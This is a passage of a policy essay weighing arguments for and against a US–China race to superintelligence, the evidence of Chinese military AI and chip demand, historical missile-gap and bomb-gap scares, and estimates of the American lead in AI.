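Katzke and Futerman do not defend the first two steps of their argument, which they take from advocates of racing such as Aschenbrenner. The argument therefore does not work against someone like Ding, who wants his country to use AI widely and does not expect any one system to be decisive. They acknowledge that a state can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

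To support the third step, they argue that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The Americans might hide the project, but it would need too many chips and too much electricity to stay hidden. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety. This last point is a real problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead long enough to use some of it for safety work, because a lead that long is what would tempt China to attack.

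They dismiss the first possibility too quickly. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders had probably not grasped the importance of AGI, and he wanted to start before they did. That is a good reason to start early, although a large American project might alert them. A fourth possibility is that China would understand the threat and still not attack a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless data centres, though they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even, as Katzke and Futerman recall in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

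The sixth step turns on game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both lose. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which racing is the better choice only if the other side races. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
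| **State holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the state, 2 for the rival |
| **State races** | 2 for the state, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

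But the result depends heavily on the numbers. In their table, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only slightly less than the 1 it would get from racing too. Hawks think that falling under a rival's permanent control would be far worse than a score of 0 suggests. If that outcome is scored at minus 50, the state needs to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race would be nearly as bad as losing one. If mutual racing is scored at minus 40, the required confidence falls to about 56 per cent. And if a president values winning alone at 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which the state does better by racing however much it trusts its rival.

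So the argument succeeds against people who expect superintelligence to be both overwhelmingly powerful and very hard to control. Someone who expects it to be that powerful but is confident that it could be controlled can want to race without contradiction.

### Who gains from alarm

Many people who warn about China's progress would profit if Washington believed them. Aschenbrenner had an investment fund, and Wang's company had Pentagon contracts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to gain through investments, looser rules and influence. Rendall and colleagues compare these promoters to earlier lobbies that had privileged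 information about a foreign threat and a reason to exaggerate it.

If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a good reason to check it and to give little weight to the parts that nobody can check, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Lovely weakened Helberg's claim about China more by looking for the evidence than he could have by listing Helberg's investments.

The same charge can be made against any side. Abiri teaches at Peking University, and a hawk who dismissed his article for that reason would be making the same mistake. The chipmaker Nvidia earns more when US officials worry less about China, because it can then sell more chips there. Critics of the race story can also seem more numerous than they are. The Transformer article is largely based on a paper that its author wrote with three others, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, so it is not independent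 support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

### What the hawks reply

Hawks reply that if one country stops racing, that won't make its rival stop. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* states their thesis that America's best bet for making its values prevail is to try to build AI that gives it a decisive advantage, even if rivals react badly. It then questions the thesis, because a bet that looks good in isolation may turn out badly once others respond. Most critics want both sides to slow down together, so the hawks' reply is strongest against proposals for one country to stop first.

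Hawks also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement, and Katzke and Futerman partly agree. They draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail because civilian and military AI are so alike and so widespread. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see.

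That exception looks less secure than it did in 2024. American companies use very large data centres both to train their most capable models and to serve ordinary customers, so a satellite photograph cannot show which companies are working towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers will eventually be able to use widely available hardware.

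In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will build it anyway. To change its mind, an agreement would need inspectors good enough to cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to below 10 per cent.

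The hawks' third reply is that Chinese programmes are real. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, and in January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least a trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years. Critics can accept all of this, because an army that buys AI for its drones is not necessarily trying to build superintelligence. The hawks' evidence justifies defences against Chinese drones, but does not by itself justify a Manhattan Project for AI.

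### From shared research to a ban

The mildest proposals do not require either country to slow down. Rendall and colleagues want existing international forums on AI safety to include Chinese experts, and any state that learns how to control advanced AI to publish the method. No government benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, a method for making AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

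Other proposals would set up an international agency to regulate superintelligence, or an international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research, much like the postwar plans for atomic energy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

More than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies also called for restraint in July 2026, warning of "a real risk" that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the warning, apparently from the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). The scientists' warning is somewhat more credible because a slowdown could cost them money. A cynic could answer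 that it also advertises how powerful their products are.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the full Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy their systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* calls a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

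The bill's sponsors define superintelligence broadly, as AI that outperforms people "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Katzke and Futerman use the word only for systems that vastly exceed people at nearly everything, so the bill would ban AI much weaker than the kind they fear. The American pause would also begin before any other country had agreed to one, which leaves the bill open to the hawks' first reply.

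Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it was unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That month, ten House members from both parties made the more modest request that their leaders speed up existing bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Sanders bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but overriding a veto by Trump would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

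## Is the rival really racing?

People who argue about racing China often mean very different things by "race". When Jacob Helberg told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, he could have meant that China wants to lead the world in AI, that its armed forces are adopting AI, that its leaders are seeking AGI, or that they have a crash programme to build it. There is plenty of evidence of ambition and of military adoption, but little of it helps establish whether a crash programme exists.

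### The wish to lead

Chinese leaders say openly that they want to lead in AI. The 2017 plan set a target date of 2030, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China had to master core AI technologies. Chinese companies are also competing well. In a November report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models.

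It is less clear what China wants to lead in. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets a target of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but no target date for AGI. In July 2025, Xi complained that officials kept proposing the same projects, in AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked whether every province really needed them. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China was running several AI races at once, including for efficiency, adoption and AI in the physical world.

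*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Commission, explains how one of these works. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge little for their best products, so more people use and adapt the models, which helps the labs improve them and attracts still more users. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. The House committee regards the same openness as a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent on China. Either way, China is trying to lead, but its methods are closer to those Ding recommends than to those Aschenbrenner recommends.

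### What the Chinese army is buying

Pentagon officials wrote in their December 2025 annual report to Congress on China's military that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models during 2024. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes their view that such models could help with coding for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. The officials thought China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian research towards military needs, gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA) an opportunity to use the new models. This does not prove that the PLA is using them.

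The PLA's requests for proposals, which are public notices inviting companies to bid for work, are better evidence. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger collection. They then had a language model translate them, read a large subset, and checked the translations against the Chinese. This first study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly leaves out robots, satellites and chips.

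The requests were specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many concerned finding American ships and submarines, and others asked for tools to make deepfakes or recover deleted data from phones. The PLA also wants software that helps officers make decisions, partly because its leaders do not trust the officers' judgment.

But most of the budgets were small, and many contracts were to last only three to six months. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. Their sample has other limits:

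- It contains no classified documents, so a secret programme would not appear in it.
- A request shows what the PLA wanted. It does not show whether any company delivered a system, or whether the system worked.
- The category is broad. It includes virtual reality and data management, and the notices about maintaining networks seldom mentioned AI techniques. The researchers chose to include doubtful cyber cases.
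- The notices are no longer online and the researchers do not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

The figure of 9,000 is therefore a poor measure of how much military AI China has. Contracts the PLA has awarded are somewhat stronger evidence, because they commit money. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* describes an earlier CSET study of 2,857 award notices from the same two years. Only 338 of the 1,560 suppliers won more than one contract, which also looks like experimentation. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) covered nearly 350 contracts from 2020, but the two collections are too different to give a growth rate.

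At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed underwater drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade shows that the machines exist and that the government wants people to see them, but it doesn't show how well they would fight.

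### The army's search for Nvidia chips

The US-China Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, found that the PLA was trying to get around American export controls to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, because Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon were still not good enough. The PLA wants the Nvidia chips for "intelligentised warfare", its term for bringing AI into weapons, command and logistics.

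*算力缺口「相當大」！* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, cites procurement records in which PLA-linked units sought four kinds of Nvidia chip between 2019 and 2025. The stated uses were cyber security, nuclear simulation and AI development. The headline of AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) gives AI weapons as the only use, which is narrower than those records support, since nuclear explosions can be simulated without AI.

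The finding is good evidence of military demand, and Probasco and colleagues found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips too. But we can't infer anything about AGI from it without knowing how many chips the PLA wanted. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and universities had been buying Nvidia chips in small batches. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which does military research, had bought six to train a model. Elon Musk's company xAI put about 100,000 into a single data centre that year. Six chips are enough to train a model to recognise ships in photographs, but not to build the world's most capable model.

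Chinese companies have had access to far more chips than that. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that they rented Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres, a practice that new American rules restricted in November. They also bought 2.4 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia's older Hopper chips under licence in the third quarter of 2026, before Nvidia stopped shipping them. A Chinese AGI project would be more likely to come from these companies than from the PLA.

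### AGI as an aim

The leaders of some Chinese companies want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made it his company's main objective in February 2025, when Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. But these goals don't prove that the Chinese government has a crash programme, just as American companies' pursuit of AGI doesn't prove that the US government has one.

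The evidence about the state is harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the following month Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. The Chinese phrase can mean artificial general intelligence or simply general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many jobs. The first translation makes the documents much more alarming, and the officials may not all have meant the same thing.

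Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for AGI, although DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. The targets in AI Plus support his view. His judgment rests largely on what officials say and fund in public, so it does not rule out a private change of mind. For now, there is good evidence that China's companies are seeking AGI, but it is doubtful that its government is.

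### A crash programme for chips

China runs large state-led technology projects. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee published its recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of fields that includes chips, machine tools and basic software. AI models are not on that list but appear elsewhere in the document, mostly as something for the rest of the economy to adopt.

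The closest Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project also concerns chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen, including former employees of the Dutch company ASML, had secretly built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. Some of Reuters' sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, but the government hoped it would by 2028.

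Hawks can reasonably infer from this that the state could be hiding an AGI project too, since it had directed the work for years before the public learned of it. Better chips would also help China build AGI later. But they would help it build phones, cars and missiles as well, and a government that feared losing its chip supply would want them whatever it thought about AGI.

A shortage of chips would make a Chinese AGI project difficult. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official who favours export controls, told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. At that ratio, a Chinese project would need 500,000 to 800,000 Huawei chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's. An American export official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private analysts expected several times as many. The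 US-China Commission calls the resulting gap in computing power "substantial".

The chip shortage could also be a reason to start a crash programme, because a government with too few chips for everybody might give them all to one team. China's government has not visibly done this. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others train competing models, and most of them publish their models for any American company to download. A government that expected the first AGI to determine who ruled the world would be foolish to allow that for long.

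The House Homeland Security Committee also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. If so, those developers have found a cheap way to stay close behind the Americans, but copying is much less useful for getting ahead of them.

The US-China Commission seems to have changed its emphasis since 2024. Michael Kuiken, who defended the call for a Manhattan Project that year, is now the commission's vice-chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the 30 new recommendations. Those on AI would require independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and would make chip exporters certify that sales to China do not reduce American supply. These measures deal with an industrial competitor and a modernising army, and would make sense even if the commissioners did not believe that China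 had a crash programme.

### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged rivals' weapons before. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many officials feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. That December, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 in the early 1960s. In 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet missiles to 70 American ones by 1961. By February 1960 the official forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200, but John F. Kennedy still campaigned on the missile gap that year.

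Satellite photographs settled the question. The National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961, since declassified, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), an article by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives a figure of four. That number comes from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war, and it may be closer to the truth. The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time, so it was ahead on either count.

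The cost of the mistaken belief in a missile gap is hard to separate from the cost of missiles the United States would have built anyway. President Eisenhower had given ICBMs the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of outside advisers, proposed about 44 billion dollars of extra spending over five years, slightly more than a full year's defence budget, with much of it for fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the proposal. Kennedy's administration learned in 1961 that there was no gap, but it kept expanding the missile force, which reached 1,054 ICBMs in 1967.

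Belfield and Ruhl note that officials sidelined dissenters in the Army and Navy, who had expected fewer Soviet missiles. The dissenters were right, though they also had an interest in a lower estimate, since the Air Force would get most of the money for ICBMs.

### The fear of a German bomb

Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had fled Europe and were afraid that Germany would build one first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the fear was reasonable. But in June 1942 Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and the physicists advising him concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany continued modest research. The US Army was just taking over the American project, which eventually cost about 2 billion dollars and used 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output in 1944.

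The Allies sent a team called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far German nuclear research had progressed. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. In April 1945 the team reached Haigerloch, a small town in southern Germany, where physicists had been working on a reactor in a cave. They had hung 664 cubes of uranium in heavy water but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's team had done in Chicago in December 1942.

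Belfield and Ruhl say the American scientists were right to sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. If there was even a modest chance that Hitler would get the bomb, building one first was a sensible precaution, and the later discovery that he had no serious project doesn't change that. Continuing after November 1944 is harder to defend on the same grounds. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that winter because the original reason for the work had gone, but almost none of his colleagues did. By then the government had other reasons to finish the bomb, including the war with Japan.

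Fredrik Lundberg, a reader of the article, pointed out that the Allies had other ways to stop a German bomb. They could win the war first, or attack the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water, as they did in 1943. These options would have been useful whether or not Germany was trying to build a bomb.

### Warnings that were right or came too late

Two cases cannot show how often such alarms are mistaken, especially since Belfield and Ruhl chose them as examples of error. They acknowledge that some sprints for new weapons are justified. Both cases also involve nuclear weapons, where the other side's intense secrecy left much room for fear.

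Analysts have also underestimated rivals. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA judged that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and would at least double that number within a decade. The Pentagon later estimated that China had passed 400 in 2022. Independent researchers had meanwhile found hundreds of new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs, so the increase was not just a change in how the Pentagon counted.

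| Weapon | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Possibly before the American one | No working reactor by April 1945 | Too high |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too low |
| Soviet ICBMs | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, according to the September 1961 estimate | Too high |
| Chinese warheads | At least double by about 2030 | Doubled by 2022 | Too low |

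Western intelligence has both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that the programme was much larger than Western agencies had realised. In 2002 American analysts, perhaps anxious not to repeat that mistake, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not been doing so.

Writers who worry more about weakness than about overreaction choose different cases from those Belfield and Ruhl use. Edelman and Miller (2022) argue in *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control* that Russia, China and North Korea did not respond to American nuclear restraint with restraint of their own. Matthew Kroenig, writing for the Atlantic Council later that year, cited a forecast that China would have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035. These examples are as selective as Belfield and Ruhl's. To learn how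 often gap claims are wrong, someone would have to collect all of them, including the little-known ones, and compare each with what the rival actually had.

A correct warning can also have little effect. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee tells this story to persuade Congress to act sooner on Chinese AI models, so it has a reason to present the first warning as plainly correct. The warning was also about depending on a supplier, which is a different danger from falling behind in weapons, but the episode still shows that ignoring a rival can be expensive.

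Belfield and Ruhl also thought warnings of an "AI gap" were exaggerated, because the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent, and more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in America stayed there. They were right that China was not ahead, but their reassurance from 2022 looks a little dated now that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap in language models. They also relayed a warning from Missy Cummings, an expert on AI and autonomy, that progress in AI is easy to fake, and that a country might spend heavily trying to copy a capability its rival never had.

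### Signs of a race to AGI

In each of the older cases, physical evidence showed that the analysts were wrong. Satellites photographed the missile sites, Alsos seized the German papers, and an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test. The equivalent for AI would have to be evidence of something a country does only if it is racing to AGI, rather than just modernising its army.

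Drones at a parade and PLA requests for Nvidia chips are weak evidence that China has a secret crash programme, because both would be likely without one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that such a programme exists, and then learns that PLA units want the chips. If she would expect to see this 95 per cent of the time with a crash programme and 90 per cent of the time without one, her estimate should rise only to about 10.5 per cent.

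It would be more revealing if the best Chinese labs stopped publishing and the government pooled their chips. If that is 60 per cent likely with a crash programme and 5 per cent likely without one, the analyst should raise the estimated probability of such a programme from 10 per cent to about 57 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the contrast would hold even if they changed a lot. Conversely, every new Chinese model that anyone can download is a modest reason to think that no such programme exists.

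In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed correctly that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An analyst today could similarly watch for leading Chinese AI researchers who disappear from conferences and journals, or who move together to a new institute. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities were advising prominent AI researchers not to visit the United States. This is a faint sign of tighter control, but a government might also give that advice to stop foreign companies from hiring them.

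Closed models can also have an ordinary explanation. Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its strongest models private, and a company that wants to charge for a product has good reason to do that. Cutting off paying customers would be much harder to explain commercially. If Alibaba and its competitors began turning away profitable cloud business because the state had taken their chips for a single training project, that would be strong evidence of a race to AGI, unlike a new contract for ship-recognition software.

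## Does a lead last long enough to matter?

If China did start racing to AGI, the United States would still have to decide whether being first justified a crash programme. Aschenbrenner's case for racing relies on a lead of two or three years. By most estimates the American lead in AI is now a year or less.

### Estimates of the American lead

The estimates below come from officials and from organisations that study AI models. Hindustan Times reported one that Emil Michael of the Pentagon gave at a conference, and The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) covers a talk by Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate estimate for cyber skills. The British government's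 AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests cyber skills and published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, November 2026 | Chinese and American AI | 6 to 12 months |
| Sullivan, October 2026 | Chinese and American frontier models | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
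| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Michael and Sullivan compared countries, while the four-month figure comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but only partly, since China also has closed models and America has open ones.

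Measuring a lead in months is also imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the same 8-point gap can equal four months or eight, depending on the method.

Most estimates of a lead measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A military planner would rather know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the follower is 8 points behind, the leader gains 24 points a year and the follower gains 12. The leader was at the follower's present level four months ago, but the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's present level.

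The blogger scaling01 (2026) worked out both figures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July. By the backward-looking measure, K3 was about five months behind the American frontier. By the forward-looking measure, the leading Chinese labs seemed likely to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about nine months after its release. This difference helps to explain why Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who was making a forecast, gave one of the longer estimates in PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, published in January. He expected a Chinese company to match each new American model in roughly 6 to 18 months.

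The choice of test matters at least as much. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but none of the 35 tested cyber skills, biology or work with very long documents. scaling01 found K3 only about a month and a half behind on an index that favours everyday coding. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. I am therefore wary of the claim in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, that the gap has "effectively closed".

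AISI's tests are closer to military work. Its researchers gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched on the short tasks American models released four months before it, but on the simulated attack it only matched one nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results don't measure how either country's models would do against a defended one.

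All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers have tested. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. China has unreleased models too, and a security researcher told The Cipher Brief that the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one. Most of the estimates fall between 4 and 12 months, but the real gap could plausibly be outside that range.

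### How rivals catch up

A follower has an easier job than a leader because it already knows what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. Published research helps a follower catch up even faster, although the leader can read the follower's papers too.

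Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is more controversial. It is a central part of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published with the House Committee on Homeland Security on 20 November after a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They also complain that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data.

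The chairmen write that nobody can still assume China is six months behind in cyber. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so this evidence suggests a lead only slightly shorter than six months. Their better point is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

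CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities through distillation, the others can copy them from the Chinese model. Distillation doesn't require enormous amounts of data. In its April newsletter, Epoch AI calculated that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, were enough to pass on many of DeepSeek-R1's abilities to smaller models. MiniMax, another Chinese company, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

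People disagree about how much of China's progress this explains. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently because their developers copy each American release, and that the lead might otherwise be far larger than seven months. But the lag would also be steady if Chinese researchers needed a few months to work out each new idea and train a model that uses it. In the view of Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, distillation contributed little to Kimi K3, and Chan told Congress that it can improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to Chinese labs' published innovations, which American researchers take seriously.

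The committees seem to think copying works. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they recommend a national programme to build American open-weight models, with "lawful access" to the best American models for training. American companies already borrow from Chinese ones too. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Kimi model.

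Theft could close the gap faster than any of this. Lohn (2026) warned the US-China Commission that many American AI developers are young companies that have little experience of serious espionage and make their money by giving huge numbers of people access to their systems. He also mentioned China's Thousand Talents programme, which recruits experts from abroad. Hiring probably helps the United States more, because junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living.

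### Why chips still matter

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation might let a follower manage with several times less computing, but doubts that it could close a tenfold gap. If distillation cut a follower's needs to a quarter of the leader's, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would still need two and a half times what it had to keep up.

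Export controls are one cause of China's chip shortage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they have slowed China substantially, even though American officials often took months to close loopholes. The controls affect a single training run less than they affect an industry, because a determined company can usually find enough chips to train one good model but then needs many more for experiments and for its customers.

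An army would have the same problem. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies to search enemy networks or sort through drone footage. Comparing only the best models leaves out this difference, so the American lead may be larger than such a comparison suggests.

The controls keep changing. In January 2026 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China its second most powerful chips, PolitiFact reported, and ten months later it restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. Epoch AI wrote in its April newsletter that the overall gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying it might be widening. AISI's results from July suggest the gap is narrowing, at least for cyber skills.

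### From a better model to a better weapon

In its 2025 review of weapon programmes, GAO found that major programmes expected to take almost 12 years, on average, to go from their start to an initial capability. China would have to build its weapon too, so an American lead of 4 to 12 months could still matter. If both countries took 12 years, the American weapon would arrive that much earlier, even though China would have had an equally good model for more than a decade.

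But small differences in how fast the two countries build things can easily cancel such a lead. The table compares a major weapon with two kinds of software, assuming that the rival fields each in 10 per cent less time than the leader. The six months and three weeks are invented for the example.

| | Major weapon | Software update for existing drones | Cyber tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the leader needs to field it | 12 years | 6 months | 3 weeks |
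| Time the rival saves | 14 months | 18 days | 2 days |
| With a 4-month lead in AI | Rival first by 10 months | Leader first by 3 months | Leader first by 17 weeks |
| With a 12-month lead in AI | Rival first by 2 months | Leader first by 11 months | Leader first by nearly a year |

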